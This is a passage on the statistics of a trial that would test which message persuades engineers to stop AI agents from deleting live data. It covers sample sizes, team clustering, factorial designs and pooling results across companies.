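Suppose that 30% of engineers would meet the standard after one message and 40% after another. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting such a gap if it is real (the power), with a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't (the significance level). Together these settings give a multiplier of (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85. The number of people needed in each group is then:

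7.85 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ (0.40 − 0.30)² = 7.85 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 353

A slightly more exact formula gives about 355. The two products in the first bracket measure how much individual results vary. The gap is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number.

This assumes that every engineer decides independently, but teammates share a manager, habits and often the same settings file, so eight teammates provide less information than eight strangers. Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation between 0 (no more alike than strangers) and 1 (identical). With teams of eight and a correlation of 0.05, the trial needs 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.35 times as many people, or about 480 per group (60 teams). If teammates copy each other's settings and the correlation is 0.20, it needs about 850 per group.

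Four groups of 480 make 1,920 people in 240 teams, and adding a group with no message would raise the total to 2,400 people. The total also depends on the company choosing one main comparison beforehand, such as the story against the rule. Four groups allow six comparisons, and if all the messages worked equally well, there would be roughly a one in five chance that at least one comparison would look significant.

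### Why one company may be too small

At a company with 500 engineers who run agents, each of the four groups would have 125 people, and the trial could reliably detect a rise from 30% only if it reached at least about 50%. Effects on doctors were usually much smaller. The median gain from audit and feedback, for example, was 2.7 percentage points. Detecting even a rise from 30% to 35% would take about 1,860 people per group, or more than 7,400 in all.

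The company could test with fewer people by using every combination of story, figures and rule, including none of them, which makes eight groups. Half of all teams would get the story, half the figures and half the rule, so 960 people in 120 teams could test the average effect of each, assuming the original 10-point gap. The smaller sample is enough only if each element adds about as much alone as it does with the others. That assumption may be wrong, since the leaders of the Michigan programme thought the story mattered because a checklist came with it.

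A company could also repeat the trial with each new incident and combine the results. This would be slow, and later rounds would add less information than the first because the same engineers would take part each time.

Several companies could instead run the same trial at once. Four companies with 500 engineers each would provide 500 people per group. Each company would randomly assign its own teams and compare them only with one another, so it wouldn't matter if one company started out stricter than the rest. A statistician would then combine the four differences. The companies would have to agree on the materials, the 60-day limit and what counts as permission to delete. Four companies would still be too few to show how much the effect varies between companies.

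Each company would share only the number of people in each team, the message they received and how many met the standard, so none would need to reveal an incident. But those counts would show how many engineers leave agents able to delete live data, and a lawyer might not want that on record for the reasons McGregor gives. An independent body could hold the data and publish only the combined result. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a talk at a NIST workshop, Turri (2026) proposed something similar for incidents, with an anonymous reporting channel for engineers and a national repository of checked, first-hand reports. Such a repository could also supply the trial with stories that staff had not heard.
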